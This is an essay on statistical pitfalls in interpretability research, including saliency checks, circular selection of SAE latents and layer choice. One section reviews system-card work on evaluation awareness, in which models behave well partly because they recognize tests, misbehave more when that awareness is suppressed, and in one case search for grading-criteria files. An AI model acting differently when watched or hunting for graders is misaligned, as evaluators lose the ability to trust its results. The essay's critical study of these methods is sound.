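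With enough data, much more of the brain passes the threshold. In one large experiment, signal changes timed to a simple visual task appeared in over 95% of the brain. The researchers attributed the sparse activation in ordinary maps to noise and overly strict assumptions about the shape of the response. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* likewise reports responses in nearly all regions during every task, including regions with no expected role. The regions that were also examined at rest showed no such response, so the analysis itself is unlikely to have produced the effect.

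The expected regions, such as the visual areas during visual tasks, still responded most strongly in that work. Localization is therefore real but a matter of degree, which an on/off map can't show. A response almost everywhere doesn't mean almost every region helps with the task, because a task can also change a person's breathing and head movements, which affect the measured signal.

Few attention heads have an effect of exactly zero, so the number that pass a significance threshold grows with the number of texts. For the same network, a heatmap made from 100 texts might show three active heads and one made from 10,000 texts might show fifty.

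Thresholds also exaggerate small changes in the data. Taylor and colleagues analysed a group of 47 people, then removed people one at a time. Removing one person reduced the number of active clusters by 25%, and removing another increased it by 18%. One cluster disappeared and then came back as the group shrank.

The proposed solution, transparent thresholding, shows values above the threshold in full colour with an outline and fades values below it towards transparency. If opacity falls with the square of the value, a voxel at half the threshold has a quarter of the full opacity. With this display, the maps from the shrinking group looked much more alike, although the cluster counts changed exactly as before.

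Fading makes noise visible, and readers may see patterns in it. Taylor and colleagues consider the noise useful. They scanned another salmon and found faint colours scattered across the image with no relation to the fish's anatomy, which would make any cluster that passed the threshold look suspicious. But this works only if readers can recognise noise, and heatmaps from untrained image networks often look meaningful.

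### Saliency maps from random networks

A saliency map is a heatmap of an input, usually an image, that marks the pixels most relevant to a network's prediction. It displays the influence of pixels rather than the activations of units, but it depends on the same display choices. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂S/∂x, the sensitivity of the score S for a class, such as "bird", to each pixel x. Several other methods build on this:

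- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of its pixel.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient while the image fades in from a baseline, usually a black image, and multiplies the result by each pixel's difference from the baseline.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.
- GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find the regions that matter.
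- Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the weight randomization test, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output down, until no trained weights remained. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact, with similar results.

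For the label randomization test, researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. This network has memorized its training set and does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on correct labels, the maps can't explain how the images relate to their labels.

The researchers compared maps by eye and by the rank correlation between their pixel values, with and without absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares maps patch by patch, and histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of edges.

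Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when the whole network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their maps of a bird still showed its shape after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected this similarity. When the researchers kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

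An untrained network can produce a bird-shaped map because its architecture already does some image processing. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a single filter and found that the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter's positions around that pixel are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, such as clear sky, but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced maps strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation.

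### The dispute over signs

A workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis. They defended only integrated gradients, a method they had helped invent.

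One choice was to include pixels whose values in the map could not change. Integrated gradients always assigns zero to a pixel that matches the baseline, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, like the baseline. The absolute values of two maps that share this many zeros have a rank correlation of about 0.98, even if their other values are unrelated. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. It could hardly have fallen further, because both maps are made by multiplying gradients by the same pixel values. Even two maps made by multiplying the same image by different random numbers have a correlation of 0.42.

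The other choice was to take absolute values. With signs included, the correlation between the original and randomized maps fell to zero. In an integrated gradients map, a pixel's value is positive if it raised the class score relative to the baseline and negative if it lowered it. Parts of a handwritten 8 switched from positive to negative as the network became random, and absolute values hid the switch.

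Sundararajan and Taly also pointed out a flaw in their own pictures. They had scaled each map separately to fill the range from 0 to 255. The values in an integrated gradients map add up to the network's score for the image minus its score for the baseline. This total shrank towards zero as they randomized the network, but the pictures kept their full contrast, as Map B did above.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reported correlations both with and without signs, so the two sides largely agree on the numbers. They still disagree about how much the pictures matter. Even when colours distinguished positive from negative values, Adebayo and colleagues could see the digit in maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, and they thought an analyst might mistake such a map for a legitimate one. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that people look at the images rather than the numbers and that visualizations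 need more work. They argued only that the workshop paper had failed to show that integrated gradients is unreliable, not that the method is reliable.

### Problems with the randomization test

Passing the weight randomization test does not mean that a map is good. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score. SSIM includes the factor

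(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance between maps A and B within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the two maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero on average, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as a pass. A method that drew new random numbers each time, without using the network, would score extremely well. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps explain why gradient maps score so well.

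The test also rewards maps for changing more than they should. Suppose the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, don't respond to the surface of a lake. The layers above them can't respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank before and after randomizing the upper layers.

Strong activations also tend to remain important under random weights. Binder and colleagues derived the probability that a group of weak activations outweighs a positive contribution from a group of strong ones. It is at most about 3% if the groups are the same size and the strong activations are at least ten times as large.

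Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When the researchers randomized a late layer of the image network ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores. Because the network had changed only partly, a completely different heatmap would have misrepresented it.

Guided backpropagation failed both randomization tests, but Binder and colleagues found that it identified influential patches better than plain gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients on three image networks. They blurred the highest-scoring patches in each map and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell.

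This doesn't fully vindicate guided backpropagation, because if a network relies on edges, a method that traces edges could find influential patches while ignoring the learned weights. Binder and colleagues also acknowledge that blurring produces unnatural images and that the results depend on how researchers alter the patches.

They still agree that changing a network's weights should change its saliency maps. They recommend keeping the signs and using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods by the size of the effect. Under this advice, the case against guided backpropagation still largely holds for tasks like debugging, because finding a fault in the learned weights requires a map that changes with them.

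### Recent work

Researchers still use the weight randomization test, sometimes in the form that Sundararajan and Taly criticized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image model called HiT, randomizes its layers one after another, and compares the saliency maps using absolute correlations. The paper takes the low similarity as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Using absolute values probably made the test harder to pass, since it hides changes of sign. But a low score still doesn't justify that conclusion, because random noise would also score low.

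*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still lists, among the field's false findings, saliency maps that look plausible after weight randomization and similar results for randomized language models. It also cites work in which researchers altered an image so that its saliency map changed while the prediction stayed the same. Its explanation is that several incompatible maps can fit a network's inputs and outputs equally well. A map could therefore pass every randomization test and still be only one of several possible explanations.

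The paper therefore describes comparison with a randomized network as only a minimal test. For a saliency figure, this means printing the trained and randomized networks' maps side by side, with the same signed colour scale and clipping limits. If the maps look alike, the figure is poor evidence of anything the trained network learned. If they differ, a significance test is still needed to establish whether a highlighted region is larger than chance would produce.

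## Selecting units and measuring them on the same data

Researchers often rank thousands of units by how well each one fits a hypothesis, keep the best few and plot only those. If the plot uses the same data as the ranking, the analysis is circular, which neuroscientists also call double dipping. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix this.

### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose fifty latents each have a correlation of 0.30 with sentiment across a huge corpus. In a sample of 100 texts, the measured correlations will typically miss 0.30 by about 0.09 in either direction. If the latents' errors are independent, the highest of the fifty will be about 0.49. A researcher who picks that latent and reports 0.49 overstates its correlation, because picking the highest value favors latents whose sampling error happened to be large and positive. On a new sample of 100 texts, the same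 latent's expected correlation is about 0.30.

A strict significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse. With 100 texts and a dictionary of 73,728 latents, a latent needs a correlation with sentiment of about 0.47 to pass the Bonferroni cut-off. A latent with a true correlation of 0.30 passes in only about 2% of samples, and whenever it does, the measured correlation is more than 50% too high. The latent does track sentiment, so the test result is correct, but the figure overstates the correlation.

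### Decoding random numbers

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed how large the distortion can be. The researchers used fMRI scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They asked whether they could tell from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, which judgement a person was making and what category of object was on the screen.

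The researchers first used all the scans to select voxels that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the judgement and the category with over 90% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. They repeated the whole analysis on random numbers, and accuracy was just as high.

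The researchers had already used the even runs to choose the voxels, so splitting the runs into odd and even did not make the test independent. They had kept voxels whose noise happened to follow the same pattern in both halves. When they chose voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75% for the category, which was still significant. The circular analysis had therefore created a false result for the judgement and inflated a real one for the category, and readers could not tell from the original graph which was which.

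Circular analysis can also produce a false conclusion about a region that really is active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain of 18,000 voxels with a block of 100 that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located the block by testing which voxels responded more strongly to A than to D, properly correcting for multiple comparisons. Then they compared A with B in those voxels, using the same data. The true difference was zero, but the measured difference was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations and at p < 0.01 in 9. Voxels at the edge of the block had passed the threshold partly because noise raised their response to A, and the same noise inflated the measured difference between A and B.

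Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%) of 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. Another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. A paper's main claim may not depend on its circular analysis, and measuring the distortion requires reanalysing the data.

### The dispute over brain and personality

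Circular analysis became a public controversy because of studies that correlated brain activity with personality and emotion. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a different region's response to angry speech. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that such correlations were too high to be plausible.

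Their argument starts from reliability, which is how well repeated measurements of the same people agree. Unreliable measurements weaken a correlation:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality questionnaires rarely have a reliability above 0.8 and that fMRI measurements rarely exceed 0.7. At those reliabilities, even a perfect correlation between brain activity and personality should produce a measured correlation of about √(0.8 × 0.7), which they gave as 0.74, but many published correlations were higher.

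Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and personality measures, and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. Researchers on 53 of the articles answered. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels whose activity correlated with the personality measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues ran the same procedure on random numbers for 10 simulated people with 10,000 voxels each, and got very high correlations and tidy scatter plots that seemed to rule out outliers. They also "predicted" share prices from the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska. They checked 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and kept those with the strongest correlations, which averaged −0.87.

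Selecting units on one group's data can also create a false difference between groups. In a study of jealousy, activity in the insula correlated with men's jealousy at 0.88 and with women's at −0.03. The researchers had picked the location because of its correlation in men, so only the men's figure was inflated. The pattern was reversed in another region, which they had picked for its correlation in women. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by picking a latent for its effect on English prompts and then reporting that the effect is weaker on French ones.

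In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager replied that the studies had made their inference in a single valid step. They argued that researchers had tested the whole brain against a threshold, that the regions that passed had a reliable correlation with the trait, and that the scatter plots only described this result afterwards. In their simulation, studies of typical size rarely produced large correlations from noise alone. Using Vul and colleagues' survey, they estimated that the correlations were inflated by about 0.12 on average, which they considered modest.

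In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search of the whole brain can show that a correlation exists. They also conceded that they had been careless in treating 0.74 as a limit, because it is the highest correlation to expect on average and a single sample can exceed it by chance. But 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from circular analyses. The average study had 18 participants, as their critics said, but the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12, and none had more than 16.

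They rejected the estimate of 0.12 because inflation varies with sample size, threshold and noise, and because the non-circular correlations in the comparison were probably too high as well, since journals favour significant results. Only one team had redone its analysis without the circularity, and its correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, reducing the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%. Researchers had also drawn conclusions from the inflated numbers. One group compared a circular correlation with an ordinary one and wrote that brain activity explained "nearly five times the variance" that a questionnaire did.

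Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. This explanation is compatible with circular analysis, because a small sample increases the noise, a strict threshold keeps only the results that noise has pushed up, and measuring the correlations on the same data leaves that error in the reported values. In Vul and colleagues' survey, smaller studies had larger correlations whether or not the analysis was circular.

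Later work supports the view that many early correlations were far too high. *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* cites a study of 884 people in which the largest correlation between personality and resting brain activity was 0.27. Activity during a task is a different measurement, but task data show a similar problem. In *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance*, researchers repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large group. The correlation between memory performance and brain activity varied widely in small samples, sometimes changing sign, and stabilized only in samples of more than about 500 people.

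Small samples also make effects look more local. According to *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, a whole-brain search with about 30 people will almost always find a few seemingly strong spots, whether the true effect is strong and local or weak and widespread. When the researchers drew groups of 30 from a large real data set, each group had fewer significant voxels than the full data set, but the effects in those voxels were much stronger.

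Five researchers from different sides of the dispute, including Vul and Nichols, later agreed in Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues' *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size. They also agreed that plots of selected data mislead readers who take them as independent evidence. Vul and Kriegeskorte opposed publishing circular estimates at all, while Nichols would allow it if the estimates were clearly labelled and a valid test had detected the effect. Nichols also thought that circularity caused few false positives but many inflated estimates, which seems the fairest summary of the brain–personality studies that had corrected properly for multiple comparisons.

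### Ranking latents by contrast

Researchers often search an SAE for a concept by ranking latents by how much their average activation differs between two sets of prompts, such as true and false statements. If they then draw a bar chart of the top latents' averages on the same prompts, the bars will differ between the two sets because they selected the latents for that difference.

Suppose all 73,728 latents in a dictionary are independent noise, and a researcher ranks them by their correlation with prompt type, using 50 prompts of each type. A single latent's correlation will usually be within about 0.10 of zero. But the largest of the 73,728 should be about 4.2 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.41. The top ten will all be above roughly 0.35, and the hundredth will be close to 0.30.

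Researchers often report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each set. The top noise latent has a d of about 0.9, which is a large effect by the usual convention (above 0.8), but its expected d on 100 new prompts is zero.

| Prompts used for the ranking | Largest correlation among 73,728 noise latents | Expected correlation of that latent on new prompts |
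|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0 |

These numbers are only a guide, because real latents are not independent and their activations are not normally distributed. Latents that fire together count as fewer independent latents, which lowers the maximum. Latents that fire on few prompts can behave more erratically. The problem nearly disappears with 10,000 prompts, but many contrast sets contain a few dozen or a few hundred.

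*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) includes a small exploratory analysis that shows how selection shapes a figure. The researcher sorted philosophical prompts into classes, such as paradoxes and underdetermined cases, and searched 16,384 latents for two candidates per class, requiring each candidate to have its highest average activation in that class. The figure shows average activation by class, so the selection rule guarantees that each candidate peaks in its own class. One latent fired on 9% of paradoxes and on no other prompts, but a search of thousands of sparse latents is likely to find some that fire on a few prompts of one kind. The researcher presents the candidates as leads for further work and warns that they do not establish that "paradox neurons" exist.

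*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) avoids the problem by setting prompts aside before the search. For each model, the researchers wrote 1,750 prompts across seven domains. They used 1,400 pairs of contrasting answers to find the latent with the largest average difference in activation, out of 32,768 or 65,536 depending on the model, and kept the other 350 prompts for evaluation. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) likewise selects latents by the difference between class averages, then trains a probe on them and reports its accuracy on test data from 113 data sets. A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), considers a correlation on training data weak evidence for a claim about prediction and calls for held-out results compared with a relevant baseline.

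### When new prompts share the same flaw

Testing on held-out prompts corrects for luck in a ranking, but it does not show what the latent responds to. If every prompt about deception in the original set mentions money, a latent that responds to money will rank highly, and it will do just as well on new prompts that also mention money.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents that seemed to represent reasoning. They compared activations on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning and kept the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's d. Because reasoning texts also use words like "wait" and "therefore" more often, they then inserted the few tokens that most strongly activated each latent into texts without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, this was enough to activate between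 45% and 90% of the selected latents.

For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote texts that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning in ways that did not activate the latent. None of the latents met all the criteria for a reasoning latent.

Ma and colleagues suggest that SAEs are partly responsible. A cue such as "wait" looks much the same each time, so one direction can represent most of it. Reasoning takes many forms, so its signal may be spread over a hundred directions, each with a component about a tenth of the vector's total length. An SAE's sparsity penalty removes small values, so it keeps the cue and removes much of the reasoning signal. They derive this from a deliberately simplified model and offer it only as motivation for their experiments.

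Their measurements also involve some selection. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each latent by the strongest effect, which tends to raise the share of latents that look sensitive to single words. Their definition is also strict. It requires one latent to respond to reasoning in any wording, so a network could represent reasoning across many latents and still fail the test. The results are good evidence against labelling these individual latents "reasoning", but the networks may still represent reasoning in some other way.

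### Filters change the denominator

Before ranking anything, researchers also drop units and examples that seem useless or hard to interpret. A filter that doesn't depend on the outcome does not inflate the effect the way ranking does, but every filter changes the group that a percentage refers to.

| What the researcher drops | Example | Result without the filter | Result with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
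| Dead and rare latents | Of 1,000 latents, 200 fire too seldom to score, and 400 of the others get a label that passes a test | 40% of latents have a label that passes | 50% |
| Latents that are hard to label | The same 1,000 latents, with only the 400 successes shown | 40% | 100% |
| Dense latents | 400 of 73,728 latents fire on 20% of tokens each, and an average token activates 160 latents | The figure covers all active latents | It covers half of those on an average token |
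| First tokens | A latent fires only on the first token of each ten-token prompt | It fires on 10% of tokens | 0% |
| Wrong answers | A latent fires on 540 of 600 prompts that the model answers correctly and 100 of 400 that it gets wrong | It fires on 64% of prompts | 90% |

Dropping dense latents excludes a much larger share of the active latents than of the dictionary. In the example, they make up only 0.5% of the dictionary but half of the latents active on an average token.

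First tokens often have abnormally large activations that have little to do with the text, which is a good reason to drop them. Dropping them removes only 0.2% of the data from a 512-token sequence, but 10% from a ten-token prompt. It can also make a latent that fires only on first tokens look dead.

Dropping wrong answers makes sense when studying how a network produces the right answer, but it removes the cases that could show whether a unit contributes to success. If the latent in the last row had fired on 360 of the 400 wrong answers, it would fire on 90% of prompts whether the model was right or wrong, and the filtered figure would look the same.

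Several recent SAE evaluations filter latents because their tests need a minimum number of examples. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that uses 80 texts per latent, so it excludes any latent that fires on fewer than 80. It then draws 20 latents from each of four groups, ranked by how much they contribute to the SAE's output. This keeps the test from covering only the most prominent latents, but it still leaves out the rare ones.

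*Shaped SAEs* does not score latents with fewer than 20 activating passages. It separately reports the share of latents that fire at least once, which gives readers some idea of how many were left out. For each remaining latent, a language model uses a written description to sort 16 passages into those that activate the latent and those that do not. The researchers published example pages for every latent that scored above 0.7, meaning at least 12 of 16 correct. Tossing a coin would reach that score about 4% of the time, so a large collection could include some worthless descriptions that passed by chance. Readers who browse only these pages will also think the dictionary is better than it is.

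### Selected latents as safety evidence

AI companies have begun using selected latents as evidence in system cards, the reports they publish about a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) examines evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, its test results may not predict how it behaves in real use.

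Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. For each of several sets of prompts, they ranked the latents, which Anthropic calls features, by how much their average activation had increased. The feature numbers run past one million, so a top-ten list includes at most one feature in 100,000. The researchers highlighted four features, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". A figure shows their average activations in the two versions on eight sets of prompts, including the sets used for the rankings.

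The increases in the figure come from the same prompts as the ranking, so they don't independently confirm it. Anthropic doesn't describe checking them on held-out prompts, but the separate rankings provide a partial check. "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first, fifth, first and third on four different tests of misaligned behaviour. A feature that rose by luck on one test would be unlikely to rank so high on the other three. The evidence for "Fictional content and entities" is weaker because it appeared on only one of the four lists, in seventh place.

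The four highlighted features fill 10 of the 40 places on these lists. Many of the other places go to features with labels such as "Colons after JSON field names in schemas". An automated system wrote most of the labels, but people rewrote those of all four highlighted features. The rewriting may have made those labels more accurate, but it also gave the features that fitted the story more attention than the rest.

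Anthropic also ran two control sets. On ordinary documents, feature activations hardly changed between the two versions. On random chat questions, they changed a lot, but mostly in features related to chat formatting. The features about fakery were not in the top ten there, so their increase was not just a general side effect of training.

A separate experiment tested whether such features affect behaviour. Researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's activations, one at a time, while it worked through 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave. Ten of the directions were SAE features and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. Without suppression, the model said in over 80% of scenarios that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any one direction made such remarks less common. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% for the most effective directions, but for most it was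 1–5% or stayed at zero.

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with the same strength as the chosen ones. Remarks about testing fell less than with the chosen features, and misbehaviour stayed at zero. If each random feature ran on all 100 scenarios, that is zero cases in 1,000, so chance is unlikely to explain eight cases in 100. The effect is probably real, but 8–9% overstates its usual size because it is the highest of 14 results. The researchers also tuned the intervention's strength to make the effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent. The controls matched the strength of the SAE features but not that of the four contrast directions, whose strengths varied.

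The effect was much smaller on other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression produced one or a few cases of misbehaviour, and in scenarios about financial crime it produced none. Anthropic concluded that the model behaves well partly because it is aware of being tested, and that the effect depends heavily on the scenario.

A short summary leaves out much of this detail. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that the features "lit up" when the model read the emails in a blackmail test. That is accurate, but a reader could easily think that researchers had looked inside the model and found just four features active, when they had picked those four from over a million.

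Comparing two versions of a model also requires a noise floor, which measures how much latents differ between versions for irrelevant reasons. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) includes one. The researchers trained small models to have hidden quirks, such as one about Italian food, and used an SAE to compare them with the original models. They measured how much of the difference involved latents with labels related to the quirk. On generic prompts, none of the models rose above the noise floor by one of their measures, although the quirks were known to be present. The models had only about a billion parameters and the researchers used a single SAE, so larger models may give clearer results.

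In April 2026, Anthropic used contrast-based features more widely in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers listed concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour in advance, and an automated system built contrasting examples to find features for each one. Listing the concepts first made it harder to pick features simply because they supported a story. However, the researchers also added features they had noticed while reading particular transcripts.

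They used the features to search transcripts from the model's training. They flagged a transcript as suspicious if a feature's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile in a calibration set, so each feature flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble that set. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one feature's threshold. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which a feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as a fictional character's lies. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

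This is a sensible way to find bad behaviour, and people can confirm each case by reading the transcript. In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched for files that contained the grading criteria for its task. But readers cannot judge how reliable the feature is from the published examples, because the filter removed cases in which the feature fired and nothing was wrong. Estimating its reliability would require the number of flagged transcripts and the number discarded at each step.

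Other parts of the investigation had better controls. When Anthropic suppressed three contrast directions related to evaluation awareness, misbehaviour increased moderately. Directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, had smaller or insignificant effects. In a study of destructive actions, researchers tested many directions and reported three groups that reliably changed the model's behaviour. The sizes of those effects may be inflated because the groups were selected for having them. But in transcripts where the researchers had not intervened, activations along the same directions also differed before destructive actions, as expected from the experiment.

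Anthropic also measured a base rate for evaluation awareness, using a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. After removing audit transcripts that openly mentioned testing, it found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, compared with seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) from ordinary internal use. A probe built by contrasting prompts agreed only weakly with these descriptions. Both methods flagged the four detailed examples in the card, so those examples are probably clearer than a typical case. The comparison between 7.6% and 0.3%, however, includes turns whose descriptions showed no signs of awareness.

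## Choosing which layer to show

A language model can have dozens of layers, but the main reported number or heatmap often comes from only one. Some researchers measure every layer and report only the best, which exaggerates the effect. Others show one layer as if it were typical, which hides differences between tasks and models. Smoothing a curve over neighbouring layers can also change where the effect appears to be.

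### The best of 32 layers

Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers to separate true statements from false ones, then tests every probe on the same 200 statements, half of them true. If the activations contain no information about truth, each probe should get about 50% right, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent results is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean:

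expected best accuracy ≈ 50% + 2.07 × 3.5% ≈ 57%

A probe at a layer chosen in advance would reach 57% by chance only about 3% of the time. The best of 32 layers will therefore often look significant even when there is no signal. The table gives the expected best accuracy for other cases, assuming no signal and independent layers.

| Test examples | Best of 12 layers | Best of 32 layers | Best of 80 layers |
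|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| 200 | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 53% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 51% | 51% |

In a real model, neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream's contents, so they are not independent and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained maps that predict the next token from a layer's activations. They found that a map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss in performance.

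This similarity reduces the inflation. If the 32 layers fell into eight groups of four, and the probes within each group made identical mistakes, the researcher would have only eight chances at a lucky result, and the expected best accuracy would be 55%. If all 32 probes made identical mistakes, it would be 50%.

Similarity between neighbouring layers makes a false peak more convincing. Independent noise produces a jagged curve, and most readers would distrust a single spike. When neighbouring layers share their errors, a chance error that raises the result at layer 14 also raises the results at layers 13 and 15, so the curve climbs smoothly to a peak and falls again. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the network gradually builds up the information and then discards it.

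A permutation test that retrains all 32 probes after each shuffle of the labels accounts for these correlations, so nobody has to guess the effective number of independent tests.

### Choosing the layer on separate data

As with latents, measuring the chosen layer on held-out data removes the inflation. The most direct test of how much this matters comes from *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026), which studied six networks that analyse electrical brain activity recorded from the scalp, not language models. It probed successive stages of each network and picked the best stage in two ways, by test score and by score on separate validation data. Picking by test score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case, on a scale from 0 to 1.

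Researchers often use a layer curve as evidence that a middle layer holds more usable information than the last one. If they pick the best stage using the test data, that stage cannot score below the last one on those data, because the last stage is one of the candidates. When Jeon and colleagues chose the stage on validation data instead, the comparison reversed in 9 of 36 cases.

The inflation can also be tiny. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They split the examples into three parts and tested each part at the layer that had done best on the other two. Reporting the peak of the curve would have added 0.001 to 0.019 to the accuracy, depending on the task. They used 800 examples per task and probed 12 layers of each model. At that size, the inflation on a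 two-choice task would be only about 0.03 even if the probes found no signal and the layers' results were independent.

A score can be reliable even when the choice of the best layer is not. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), where the score is a partial correlation, the top three layers of each model differed by less than 0.015, and those of Mistral 7B by 0.0006. One model's score at a fixed layer changed by more than that between datasets, falling from 0.275 on validation data to 0.236 on test data. Such small differences between layers cannot establish which one is best, but they do show that the choice among the top few hardly matters.

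Acharya and colleagues were similarly careful about where a signal begins. In one of their tasks, the probe at the answer position overtook the probe on the word itself at a median of 77% of the way through the smaller models and 59% through the larger ones. They did not count this difference as a finding because it was significant in only one of four comparisons, and with 12 probed layers they could locate the crossing only to within about 8% of the network's depth.

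Choosing a layer on separate data can still give a bad result if the data don't resemble the cases of interest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model. For two of them, the standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5, where they were weak or close to chance on most evaluations. The researchers switched these two to a rule based on role-play examples, which selected layers 22 and 36. The new layers were not better on every evaluation. One probe's scores ranged from 0.292 to 0.505 across the evaluations at layer 5, and from 0.000 to 0.956 at layer 36. The researchers reported both sets of results, so readers can see the effect of changing the rule.

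### One layer as typical

Steering experiments show that one layer can be a poor substitute for others. In steering, a researcher adds a direction to one layer's activations to push the model towards a behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) lists the best layer for one steering method on four tasks.

| Task | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |
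| Sycophancy | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Refusal | 20 | 10 | 8 |

A researcher who studied refusal in Mistral and called layer 8 typical would be wrong about other tasks and other models. A list of best layers also doesn't show how well steering works at those layers. At Qwen's best layer for refusal, the anti-steer rate (how often steering backfires) was still 71%.

Comparing the chosen layer with random ones shows whether choosing it improved the result. *TopoSteer* (2026) includes this control. On one of its two measures for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, random layers beat every selection method in two of six comparisons, by 98.2 to 98.0 in one of them. On the other measure, the paper's own method beat random selection in five of six. Careful selection seems to help, but less consistently than readers would infer from a figure that left out the random layers.

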